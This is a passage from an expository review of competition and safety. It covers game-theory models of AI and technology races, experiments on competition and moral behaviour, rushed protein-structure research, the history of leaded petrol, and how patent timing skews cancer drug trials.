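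Making the technology safer can increase the danger. In one illustration of the model, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have if its chance of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Just above 17 per cent, the laggard holds back, and above about 20 per cent, neither state uses the most powerful version until it has mastered the technology. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from just above 17 per cent to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, because the laggard starts deploying. Further improvements reduce the danger, and safety improvements in general are more likely to help when enmity is high, since very hostile states would have deployed the dangerous version anyway. Reducing enmity never increases the danger in the model.

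Stafford and colleagues calculated these results for the least dangerous equilibrium, the safest pair of strategies that neither state would want to abandon. Real rivals could easily end up in a more dangerous one. The result about laggards also depends on the assumption that a state can win from behind, which is more plausible for a surprise weapon than for a technology where the leader's advantage keeps growing.

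### How far two firms go before they stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked how far competitors will push a technology if each further step might destroy their whole industry. They asked this partly because the heads of two AI companies had said they would prefer to slow down if their rivals did too.

Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and neither can restart. A firm earns more when its own technology is better and less when its rival's is. While either firm is still advancing, there is a risk of disaster, measured by the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens given that it hasn't happened yet. The risk works as if a disaster happens when the more advanced firm reaches some unknown level of technology. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and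 they keep earning from what they have built.

To decide whether to go on, a firm compares the hazard rate with the proportional gain in its profits from going on. Suppose its future profits are worth *V*, and a bit more technology would raise them at a rate of 8 per cent per unit of time. If the hazard rate is 5 per cent, then going on for a short time *dt* gains it 0.08*V dt* and costs it 0.05*V dt* on average. It should go on. The size of *V* doesn't matter, because the firm is risking the same profits that it hopes to increase. In general, if *π* is the firm's profit and *a* its level of technology, it goes on as long as

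d(log *π*)/d*a* > hazard rate.

A firm's gain from advancing depends on its rival's position, which puts a lower and an upper bound on where the firm will stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never lowers the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, and usually raises it. The gain is therefore smallest when the rival has made no progress, and the lower bound is the point where a firm would stop in that case. The upper bound is the point where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and believed that the rival was about to stop. While both firms are still advancing, this belief is repeatedly wrong, and it makes continuing look more profitable than it is.

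For example, suppose the firms have levels of technology *a* and *b*, and the first firm's share of a fixed profit is

(1 + *a*)/(2 + *a* + *b*).

The proportional gain from raising *a* is then

(1 + *b*)/[(1 + *a*)(2 + *a* + *b*)].

Suppose the hazard rate is constant at 0.05. If the rival is at zero, the gain is 1/[(1 + *a*)(2 + *a*)], which equals 0.05 when (1 + *a*)(2 + *a*) is 20, so the lower bound on *a* is 3. If the firms are level, the gain is 1/[2(1 + *a*)], which equals 0.05 when *a* is 9, the upper bound. The more advanced firm will therefore stop at a value of *a* from 3 to 9.

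If both firms go to 9, each gets half the profit, the same as at zero, but the risk of disaster is 36 per cent, compared with 14 per cent if they stop at 3. They would do best if neither started. But if only one stops at 3, the other goes on to about 6.2 and takes 64 per cent of the profit.

The race would not end before 3, because a firm still going could gain more than it risked by continuing. It would not go past 9, because by then each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and want to stop too. A firm therefore loses no ground by stopping. Before 9, the race is like a prisoner's dilemma, in which a firm that is level with its rival gains by going on even if the rival stops. Beyond 9, it is an assurance game, in which each firm would rather stop as long as the other does.

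### Slow news and distrust

The upper bound depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. If there is a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps racing, and the danger continues, so each would rather stop second. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, although there are also equilibria in which they stop.

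In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much to each firm as racing until disaster. Racing is still an equilibrium if news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, which is extremely slow when the average wait for a disaster is only one unit. If news travels fast enough, and profits and risk meet some further conditions, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. On average they overshoot the upper bound by an amount roughly proportional to the delay in the news.

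Distrust is harder to deal with. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be of a type that never stops. In the same illustration, with an average delay of two units, the formulas imply that every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 per cent. Between 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms may stop immediately or may race for ever. Above 17 per cent, a rational firm would stop first if it thought that a rational rival was likely to keep going. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at 50 per cent, the probability that two rational firms race until disaster is at most about 4 per cent.

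These thresholds are low because the technology in the illustration is so dangerous that stopping is very attractive. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1, each firm needs to be about 38 per cent confident in its rival to avoid certain disaster. More danger makes it easier to stop in this model, so the hard cases are technologies only just dangerous enough to be worth stopping.

Faster news can also do harm when trust is low. Two firms might agree to stop on the same day, but each may be tempted to continue until it sees that the other has stopped. A firm loses less by waiting when news is fast, and if both firms wait, neither stops. At about 8 per cent confidence, the agreement to stop together breaks down once the average delay falls below 2.3 units, but neither firm is willing to stop first until the delay falls below about 0.56. A modest improvement in verification could therefore leave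 rivals worse off than either poor or very good verification would, at least if they hardly trust each other.

The model's upper bound no longer holds if firms can restart, and threats to resume could then support either a longer race or an earlier stop. If the danger remains after the firms stop, they should weigh the gain from continuing against how fast the risk is growing, rather than its level. A severe but steady danger would then not stop the race, and firms that already expect to lose everything have less reason to be careful. The firms in the model also ignore any harm a disaster would do to others, so they could stop far past the point that would be best for everyone.

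Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a possibly unsafe product now or test it first. Releasing early wins customers, but it also shows the rival whether this sort of technology is safe. When the advantage of being first is large, both firms may release too early. But when tests are unreliable and the firms' technologies are similar, each may wait for the other to find out, so that fewer firms release early than would maximise their combined profits. As the product becomes more likely to be unsafe, competition first causes premature release, then too little early release, and finally has no effect because the product is too risky for either firm to release early.

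### People in an artificial race

All these models assume that competitors calculate their best strategy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han tested how people actually behave in a race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

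Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, which mattered only if that player won or tied. Players who always chose the unsafe option reached a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on their group. The researchers expected in advance that people would act more safely when the maximum was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

The data supported neither prediction. People in the 60 and 90 per cent groups made unsafe choices about equally often, and people who took more risks in a separate test were not significantly more likely to choose the unsafe option. Comparing 60 with 90 per cent may have been a poor way to detect an effect, because both maximums are well above the point where two safe players do better than two unsafe ones, so the two groups were in much the same strategic position. But people often chose the unsafe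 option even at 90 per cent, which is hard to explain as careful calculation.

Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The clearest was that people copied their rival. The odds that a participant would make an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Participants who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

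The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just been safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded participants' first choices (p = 0.11). Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, being ahead seems, if anything, to have made another one slightly more likely. These analyses were exploratory, so the pattern is a hypothesis for another experiment to test. It would fit with the frustrated laggard described by Stafford and colleagues, though participants risked only their own winnings, not a disaster for others.

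The experiment also can't show that competition made people less safe, because everyone in it had a rival. To test that, the researchers would have needed a group that faced the same risks and rewards without a rival.

### Does competition make people behave worse?

In a much larger project, *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues did compare people with and without competition. They invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 participants in total. They randomly assigned each participant to a design and to its competitive or non-competitive version.

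In one design, participants solved puzzles and earned 10p for each correct answer they reported. In the competitive version, they got another 70p if they reported a higher score than someone else, and the team measured how much they exaggerated. In another design, people competed at a dull task for a £10 prize and then decided how much of a separate 50p to give to charity. A third gave people symbolic medals for their performance and then let them raise or lower other people's payments.

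On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If the behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the competitive group would behave worse than a random person from the other group about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect.

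Results varied across the designs more than chance can explain. Four gave clear evidence that competition made people behave worse, and one gave clear evidence that it made them behave better. Rerunning a design picked at random could plausibly show anything from a moderately large harmful effect to a moderate beneficial one. This is a good reason not to rely on any single experiment, including a famous one in which people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. When Huber and colleagues split the designs in half by how highly other teams had rated them, only the lower-rated half showed evidence that competition made behavior worse on average.

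Competition probably makes people behave a little worse, but the effect is too small to explain much of the harm blamed on it. The participants were strangers competing online for small sums, and a manager whose company may go bankrupt is under far more pressure. People in real companies and armies also have colleagues, laws and reputations to consider, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

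A more basic limit is that experiments of this kind measure whether competition changes how a given person behaves, but nobody in them goes out of business. Selection can work without anyone changing, as with Alchian's travellers. If firms that cut corners grow and careful ones shrink, the industry becomes less careful even though every manager's morals stay the same. Experiments lasting 10 or 90 minutes can't capture this effect.

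### Racing to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish them first. Their field is useful for studying a real race because a public database records measures of how well each published shape fits the experimental data. These quality measures are harder to dispute than opinions about whether a paper is good. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the database to test whether scientists rush when they fear that someone else will publish before them.

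Some proteins are much more attractive to work on than others, for example because of their role in a disease. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would get, using only what researchers could have known before they started. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race between teams than those at the 10th. Teams also finished them more than two months sooner, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

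Important proteins may be harder to work on, but adjusting for protein size reduced the difference in quality by only about 10 per cent. Hill and Stein found the same pattern when they compared different projects by the same lead researcher, so careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins can't be the whole explanation.

Their best evidence comes from publicly funded groups whose job was to work out many different protein structures and share them. These groups cared less about being first, and only 19 per cent of their structures led to a publication, compared with 83 per cent for other researchers. The public groups' structures were about 0.26 standard deviations worse for the more promising proteins than for the less promising ones, while the gap for everyone else was 0.65. If the promising proteins were equally hard for both, competition accounts for the difference of about 0.4 standard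 deviations. That is smaller than the headline figure but several times the average effect in the online experiments, although this comparison is rough because the two effects measure quite different things.

The public groups also spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while the other researchers spent less time on them. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project seemed to scientists in several fields. Those who thought it was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

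Scientists seem to rush even though losing is not a catastrophe for them. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish their work, although the winners got more attention. In the terms of the first race model, enmity here is fairly low, yet competition still reduced quality.

Rushing did give other scientists the most useful structures sooner, and later teams repaired most of the damage by working out the same structures again. But improving a structure usually requires a completely new experiment, which typically costs about $120,000. It would have been cheaper for the first team to take more time. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on these improvements since the database began in 1971.

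## Leaded petrol: a profitable additive that poisoned outsiders

Nobody could undo the harm from leaded petrol the way later teams could redo a rushed protein structure. For most of the twentieth century, cars released lead into air that everyone breathed, including people who didn't drive and had no say in what went into the fuel. Court cases and archives have since made many of the companies' private letters public, so we can see what their managers knew and what they were afraid of losing.

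### A cure for engine knock

In a petrol engine, a spark lights a compressed mixture of fuel and air, and a flame spreads across the cylinder. Knock happens when some of the mixture explodes by itself before the flame reaches it. Smil (2023) explains in *Hitting the Books* that the resulting shock waves make a pinging noise, waste fuel and can destroy the engine. Higher compression gets more power out of each gallon but makes knock more likely, so early manufacturers kept compression low. The Ford Model T compressed the mixture only about fourfold.

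General Motors (GM) wanted higher compression for two reasons. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* describes GM's rivalry with Ford, which made nearly half of the cars Americans bought before 1920. Ford's car was cheap and basic, so GM competed on comfort, style and power. Geologists also feared that American oil would run out in 20 or 30 years, and more efficient engines would make it last longer.

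Charles Kettering, who became GM's head of research, set the engineer Thomas Midgley to work on knock in 1916. Midgley, who later helped invent the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, tried whatever he could get. A little iodine worked but was expensive and corrosive. Aniline also worked, but he doubted that people would put up with the smell even if it doubled their mileage. On 9 December 1921 his team tested tetraethyl lead, a compound that chemists had known since 1853, and found that a few grams per gallon stopped the knock.

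### Lead and ethanol compared

The main alternative was ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, which engineers already knew did not knock. According to *Ethyl lead gas history* (Kovarik, 2005), blending 10 to 20 per cent ethanol into petrol prevented knock as well as adding lead did, and about two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol in fuel by 1925.

| | Tetraethyl lead | Ethanol |
|---|---|---|
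| **Dose** | About 3 grams a gallon | 10–20% of the fuel, at least 100 times as much by weight |
| **Extra cost per gallon of fuel** | About 1 cent | 2 cents for a 10% blend, if alcohol costs 20 cents a gallon more than petrol |
| **Patents** | GM could patent its use in fuel | Inventors could patent particular blends, but not the general idea |
| **Who would earn the money** | GM and its partners | Farmers, distillers and any company that sold a blend |

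The cost of adding ethanol to petrol depended on the price of alcohol, which varied enormously. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) quotes estimates by Midgley of about 7.5 cents a gallon in tropical countries and $2 a gallon from American farm waste. A 10 per cent blend could match lead's cost of 1 cent per gallon of petrol only if alcohol cost at most 10 cents a gallon more than petrol. But drivers paid about 3 cents a gallon extra for leaded petrol, and the blend could have sold at that price without a loss if alcohol cost up to 30 cents a gallon more than petrol. For a 20 per cent blend, the limits are 5 and 15 cents.

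In 1920 Midgley applied for a patent on a mixture of alcohol and one type of petrol, so ethanol was partly patentable. But a rival could have mixed alcohol with a different petrol, and any distiller could have supplied the alcohol.

Even if lead and ethanol had cost the same and worked equally well, GM and its partners would have earned about 2 cents on each gallon treated with lead and nothing on gallons treated with someone else's alcohol. In March 1923 Midgley told Kettering to expect at least a fifth of the American market, at 3 cents a gallon. With national sales of about 8 billion gallons, that comes to $48 million a year, or about $32 million after paying for the additive.

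Patentability was therefore a selection pressure, because companies pay to develop, advertise and defend what they can own. This is also why some promising medical research has no sponsor. Standard Oil of New Jersey, which became GM's partner, had another reason to dislike ethanol, since an ethanol blend contains less petrol. Standard also feared being left out. After meeting Kettering, the patent attorney Frank Howard warned Standard's chairman that fuel producers might have to "pay tribute to others" if someone else found the cure for knock first.

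### The rush to produce it

GM began selling leaded petrol in February 1923 without testing its effects on health. Several scientists had warned the company the year before, including Charles Kraus, who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, asked about the danger, Midgley, who was suffering from lead poisoning himself that winter, answered that the company had considered it seriously but had no experimental data.

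The chemical company DuPont, which owned about a third of GM, made most of the additive. In 1923 Irénée du Pont told a senior manager to treat the work "like a war order", because every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competition. Kovarik thinks the competition he had in mind was other antiknock fuels and better refining, since nobody else was making tetraethyl lead. The first DuPont worker died that September.

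GM then brought in Standard Oil, partly to stop DuPont from raising its prices. Standard's process was cheaper but more dangerous. DuPont's engineers refused to copy Standard's design and spent about nine months planning and building a closed system. Standard designed, built and opened its plant at Bayway, New Jersey, in less than three months. Workers there opened the reaction vessels by hand and scraped out the steaming lead residue with shovels and boots. Visiting DuPont engineers were shocked, but Standard dismissed their warnings.

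In October 1924 five Bayway workers died, some after violent hallucinations, and at least 35 others fell seriously ill. New Jersey closed the plant after about two months of operation, so Standard's haste gained it very little. Despite DuPont's caution, four workers died in its new unit that winter. Altogether, at least fifteen people died making the additive at three sites between 1923 and 1925.

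### The 1925 conference and the burden of proof

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol after the deaths. GM pointed to a US Bureau of Mines study of animals breathing exhaust fumes, which found the danger to the public "seemingly remote". But GM had paid for the study, and the contract eventually gave the right to approve anything the Bureau published to Ethyl, the company GM and Standard had set up to sell the additive. Critics also noted that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up as it would in a street.

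At a conference called by the Surgeon General in Washington on 20 May 1925, Howard, now speaking for Ethyl, described the additive as an "apparent gift of God". Kettering said that alcohol and other compounds could prevent knock, but not in the great volume of ordinary petrol. A month earlier Midgley had claimed that no other material known to science would do the job, which contradicted his own research. The organisers had planned to hear from people with other additives, but decided at the last minute that alternatives were outside the conference's scope.

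Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, wanted the companies to prove that the additive was harmless before they sold it. He complained that the authorities usually did not ban a substance until it had killed several people. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, argued that inspectors could control conditions in a factory but not across a whole country.

Most of the health officials disagreed with them. They thought it unfair to ban a useful product without definite proof of harm, and the evidence of harm to the public was unclear at the time. Some were more worried in private. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, wrote that he could agree that lead had no business in the human body. But he used rivalry between countries to justify such products, which he thought had to go ahead "if we are to survive among the nations".

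Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of experts investigated. Over about seven months, the committee compared 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, some of whom used leaded petrol. Some of those exposed had damaged red blood cells, but none had obvious lead poisoning. To estimate how much lead the public would breathe, the committee relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik points out that the engine had run for only 1,000 hours and could not have kept storing lead at that rate.

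In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, but it warned that wider use might slowly poison people and urged Congress to pay for further research. The government never did that research, and the industry paid for most later studies. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, ran a university laboratory that dominated lead research for about forty years. He argued that lead occurs naturally in the body and is harmless below a threshold. He put that threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, whereas American doctors now follow up children with levels of 3.5 or more.

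In 1925, an oil company could still refuse lead and survive. GM had given three large oil companies exclusive rights in different regions, and competitors such as Sun Oil sold other antiknock fuels. Standard's benzene blend was so popular around Baltimore and Washington that Howard didn't think leaded petrol could replace it. Ethyl opened sales to most refiners in the early 1930s, and by the end of the decade nearly 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead. A refiner that refused it then had to find a more expensive way to prevent knock or lose customers with high-compression engines. Refusing lead also did little to protect those customers, because they still breathed the lead from everyone else's cars.

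### How much harm lead did

Research began to discredit the industry's account in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. He had no background in public health, and had noticed the problem because lead kept contaminating the samples he was using to date the Earth. The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman later collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren and found that children whose teeth contained more lead did worse at school, even after he adjusted for differences such as family income.

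*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated the total IQ loss from childhood lead exposure among Americans alive in 2015. It used blood tests of 11,616 young children from national surveys between 1976 and 2016. No such surveys existed for earlier years, so it estimated blood lead back to 1940 from sales of leaded petrol, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. It then divided people born in each year into seven bands of blood lead, multiplied the number in each band by the IQ loss that earlier research associated with that level, and added up the results.

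The total was 824 million IQ points, or about 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9 points.

These numbers are much less certain than they look. They cover lead from every source, including paint and pipes, although petrol was the largest source for most of the period. The IQ total has no error range, and the figures for years before 1976 assume that the relationship between petrol and blood lead had stayed the same for decades. The estimated IQ loss comes from observational studies, in which children with more lead in their blood often have other disadvantages that researchers can't adjust for perfectly. Other errors can lead to underestimates. For example, a single blood test can miss damage from years of exposure.

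The evidence that petrol put lead into children's blood is much stronger. The average level in young American children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, as lead disappeared from petrol. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that after Shanghai began removing lead from petrol in 1997, the share of children above 10 micrograms per decilitre fell from 57.8 to 25.7 per cent within a year.

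Lead also harms adults. Type Investigations' *The Secret History of Lead* (2000) cites a 1985 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that lead-related heart disease killed up to 5,000 Americans each year before the country began to remove lead from petrol.

### How cars stopped using it

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90 per cent cut in three kinds of car emissions, none of which was lead. GM thought the best method was a catalytic converter, a device that uses platinum to break down pollutants in the exhaust. Lead ruins the platinum, so GM, which had introduced leaded petrol, now needed filling stations to sell unleaded. It had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer had profits from leaded petrol to protect. Every carmaker had to meet the same limits, so none lost customers to a dirtier rival by complying.

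In 1973 the EPA also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in their petrol. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed the decision two years later. The court ruled that the law allowed the EPA to act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm, which was close to what Henderson had wanted in 1925. The average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973. By 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams per gallon, and in 1996 the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles.

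Other countries took longer, although the World Bank estimated that switching would save more than ten times its cost in health care. A refiner that switched alone would have paid the full cost of its own switch and received almost none of the savings. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

### Was ethanol a practical rival?

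Kovarik argues that alcohol was a workable alternative to lead, and that GM's researchers knew it. In October 1921 Midgley drove a high-compression car from Dayton to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on a blend with 30 per cent alcohol. Even after leaded petrol went on sale, he privately advised navy pilots planning a Pacific flight not to risk using it, and suggested a mixture of petrol, benzene and alcohol. He and Kettering expected alcohol to replace oil eventually, and at first saw lead as a way to get high-compression engines on the road before then. They lost interest in switching to alcohol when oil turned out to be plentiful and lead profitable.

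Smil is more cautious because ethanol cost more than petrol, nobody produced enough of it, and making more would have used a lot of food crops. GM's chemist T. A. Boyd calculated that replacing all American petrol would take 46 per cent of the country's foodstuffs, but using ethanol as an additive would have taken far less. By Smil's figures, a 20 per cent blend would have taken about 9 per cent of the grain and sugar crops.

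Alcohol supply was still a serious problem. American distillers made about 100 million gallons of industrial alcohol in 1921, while a 10 per cent blend across the whole market would have needed about 800 million. The fifth of the market that Midgley hoped to win would have needed 160 million, which seems achievable within a few years. Prohibition made alcohol harder to get because the government worried that people would drink the fuel, and even GM's laboratory struggled to obtain enough for its tests. Dimitri and Effland's *Fueling the Automobile* uses relative prices and alternative markets to explain why petrol had already beaten ethanol as the main fuel for cars. Midwestern farmers tried to sell ethanol as an antiknock additive in the 1930s and failed, but British drivers could buy alcohol blends until the 1960s.

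Ethanol could probably have supplied part of the market at a somewhat higher price, but not all of it quickly. The case against lead doesn't depend on ethanol, because better refining raised petrol's octane rating, a measure of its resistance to knock, by 20 to 30 points, while the usual dose of lead added about 9. Among the other additives, benzene is poisonous, and iron carbonyl, which excited Kettering when he saw it in Germany in 1924, seemed to wear out engines. Without lead, Americans would probably have had slightly more expensive fuel or less powerful cars for some years.

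### How much competition explains

In 1923 GM could use its patents to stop others from selling leaded petrol, so it could not argue, as a firm in a prisoner's dilemma can, that a rival would do the harm if it held back. GM also did not need lead in particular to compete with Ford, since leaded petrol worked in every company's cars. The Auto Channel credits the popularity of Chrysler's high-compression models with helping leaded petrol sell. Competition explains why GM wanted a cure for knock and why its partners were in such a hurry, but market power better explains why they chose lead, because they wanted a product they could control.

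Concealment and weak regulation then protected that choice. Public anger in 1924 got leaded petrol banned in several places, even though the companies were hiding what they knew about the alternatives. The Public Health Service had no legal power to ban it nationally, so the committee would have needed striking evidence of immediate harm to justify such an unusual step. A law requiring Ethyl to prove the additive safe might well have ended the business in 1926, even with the same companies competing for the same customers.

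Competition mattered more later. Ethyl's main patents had expired by the late 1940s, and other firms began making the additive. By the 1970s nearly every country used it, including many where GM and Standard had little influence over regulators, and no single company could have stopped this by refusing to sell it. Better information was not enough to end its use either. In 1985, long after the danger had become public and a decade after unleaded pumps began to appear across the United States, 40 per cent of the petrol sold there still contained lead.

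## Cancer research: useful work that the market neglects

GM preferred lead to ethanol partly because it could patent lead. Patents also affect which drugs companies test, but the harm is harder to see because it consists of treatments that nobody developed. A drug that would save many lives can still lose money if testing takes so long that the patent has nearly expired when sales begin.

### Why slow trials don't pay

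A US patent lasts 20 years from the date a company applies for it. Drug companies apply before they start testing in people, because a rival might otherwise patent the drug first, or a leak might make it unpatentable. Testing then typically takes up about eight of the 20 years, according to *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023). Once the patent expires, competitors can sell copies, and prices fall towards the cost of production, as *Pharma Patent Challenges* (2026) describes.

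The length of a cancer drug trial depends heavily on how long the patients are likely to live. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually wants evidence that a drug extends life, which takes longer to collect when few patients are dying. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A biotechnology company paid for one, which enrolled men whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body and took 3 years. The US National Cancer Institute paid for the other, which enrolled men whose cancer had not spread and took 18 years.

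Suppose two drugs differ only in how long their trials take. Each costs $1 billion to test. Once on sale, each gives patients $300 million of benefit a year until 50 years after the patent application, and earns its maker $100 million a year until the patent expires.

| | 4-year trials | 16-year trials |
|---|---|---|
| **Years on sale under patent** | 16 | 4 |
| **Company's revenue** | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion |
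| **Profit after testing** | $0.6 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| **Total benefit to patients** | $13.8 billion | $10.2 billion |

The slow drug benefits patients 74 per cent as much as the fast one but earns only a quarter as much, so the company drops it. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 extends a drug's patent by half a year for each year of trials, up to five years, provided the drug has no more than 14 years of protection on the market. The slow drug would get the full five years, which would raise its revenue to $900 million, still $100 million too little for the company to develop it.

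This example treats a dollar in 40 years' time as equal to a dollar today. Budish and colleagues use a model that gives later years less weight. If companies are as patient as society, the share of a drug's useful life that falls under patent is

1 − *δ*^(20 − *t*),

where *t* is the length of the trials in years, up to 20, and *δ* is the value of a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now, allowing for the chance that a better drug comes along. If *δ* is 0.95, the share is 56 per cent for the fast drug and 19 per cent for the slow one. Companies may also be less patient than society, for example because managers care too much about short-term results. If they discount each year by a further 5 per cent, the protected years are worth only 34 and 8 per cent of what the drug's whole useful life is worth to society.

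### Fewer trials for patients who live longer

Budish and his co-authors tested whether companies avoid slow research. They counted the trials in a National Cancer Institute registry from 1973 to 2011 and matched them with records of how long American patients survived, dividing the patients into 201 groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread.

There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, although only about 10 per cent of these patients survive for five years. There were about 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, which have a five-year survival rate of about 70 per cent. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients with recurrent cancer, who usually have poor prospects, while only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a 10-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with 8.7 per cent fewer trials, or about 11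 per cent fewer after adjusting for the number of patients. The pattern was similar across different stages of the same cancer.

This could have an innocent explanation. Dying patients may be more willing to pay for a new drug, or early cancers may offer fewer scientific opportunities. Researchers can test these explanations by looking at blood cancers, because doctors can judge a leukaemia drug by its effect on blood cells and bone marrow long before they know whether patients live longer. Such a substitute for survival data is called a surrogate endpoint. In a sample of FDA approvals, 92 per cent of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53 per cent of those for other cancers.

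Blood cancers with higher survival rates had, if anything, more trials. If demand or scientific difficulty explained the pattern, blood cancers should have shown it too. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers, and 59 to 78 per cent more after adjustments for market size. But the numbers were similar among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate saves little time, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are simply easier to study. The slower blood cancers in particular may still have been more promising than other slow cancers.

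A government that cared only about patients would also prefer quick trials, because they benefit patients sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. Where the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6 per cent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 per cent fewer privately funded ones. Public funders paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor.

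The FDA had approved only six drugs to prevent cancer. Two of them, including tamoxifen for breast cancer, relied on publicly funded trials, and the other four relied on surrogate endpoints. The makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for instance, could show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the cancer, without waiting to see who developed it.

### The estimate of 890,000 life-years

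Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, except among the deadliest, where the two did about equally well. The researchers calculated what the survival rate for each other group would have been in 2003 if it had improved as blood cancers did. On average, it would have been 13.2 percentage points higher. In their data, going from 0 to 100 per cent five-year survival corresponds to 8.1 more years of life, so the average gain per patient is

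0.132 × 8.1 ≈ 1.07 years.

They made this calculation for each group, multiplied by the number of Americans diagnosed in 2003, and got a total of 890,000 life-years. At $100,000 per life-year, that is worth $89 billion for a single year's patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion, or from 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years.

Even that range assumes that other cancers would have responded to extra research as well as blood cancers did, and that equally good surrogates exist for them. The total also includes gains that quicker trials would bring even if companies had perfect incentives, so it overstates the loss caused by the market's bias alone. Earlier diagnosis probably introduces an error in the other direction. It can raise five-year survival without anyone living longer, and because screening expanded most for cancers such as breast and prostate,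 this would make the advantage of blood cancers look smaller. The study provides much stronger evidence that trial length affects research than it does about how many years of life could be gained.

### Market size, price and ownership

Directed technical change is economists' general theory of what people choose to invent. John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when labour or some other input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. In the model used in *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023), scientists choose between two technologies and work on whichever pays better. An invention pays more if it has more users or sells at a higher markup over its cost.

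Market size clearly affects which medicines are developed. In one study that Acemoglu reviews, a 1 per cent increase in the market for a type of drug, caused by changes in the population's age, led to about 4 per cent more new drugs of that type. In another, the number of trials for certain vaccines grew about 2.5 times after the US government expanded the market for them.

High prices can also draw research towards scarce goods. During the American Civil War, a naval blockade cut Britain off from its main supply of cotton, and British inventors soon developed many new machines for spinning other varieties, such as Indian cotton. In the model, the larger market attracts more research if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other, and the scarcer product attracts more if they can't.

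Ownership matters too, as it did for GM. No company would pay for a trial to test whether an exercise routine prevents heart disease, because anyone could use the result for free. *Alternative Cancer Therapeutics* describes the same problem with natural compounds that companies can't patent. Many of those compounds may be useless, but without trials it is hard to know which.

The market misdirects research when companies capture a larger share of the benefit from one technology than from another, or when one technology harms outsiders. Acemoglu compares the ratio of technology 2 to technology 1 that would be best for society with the ratio the market produces. The first divided by the second is

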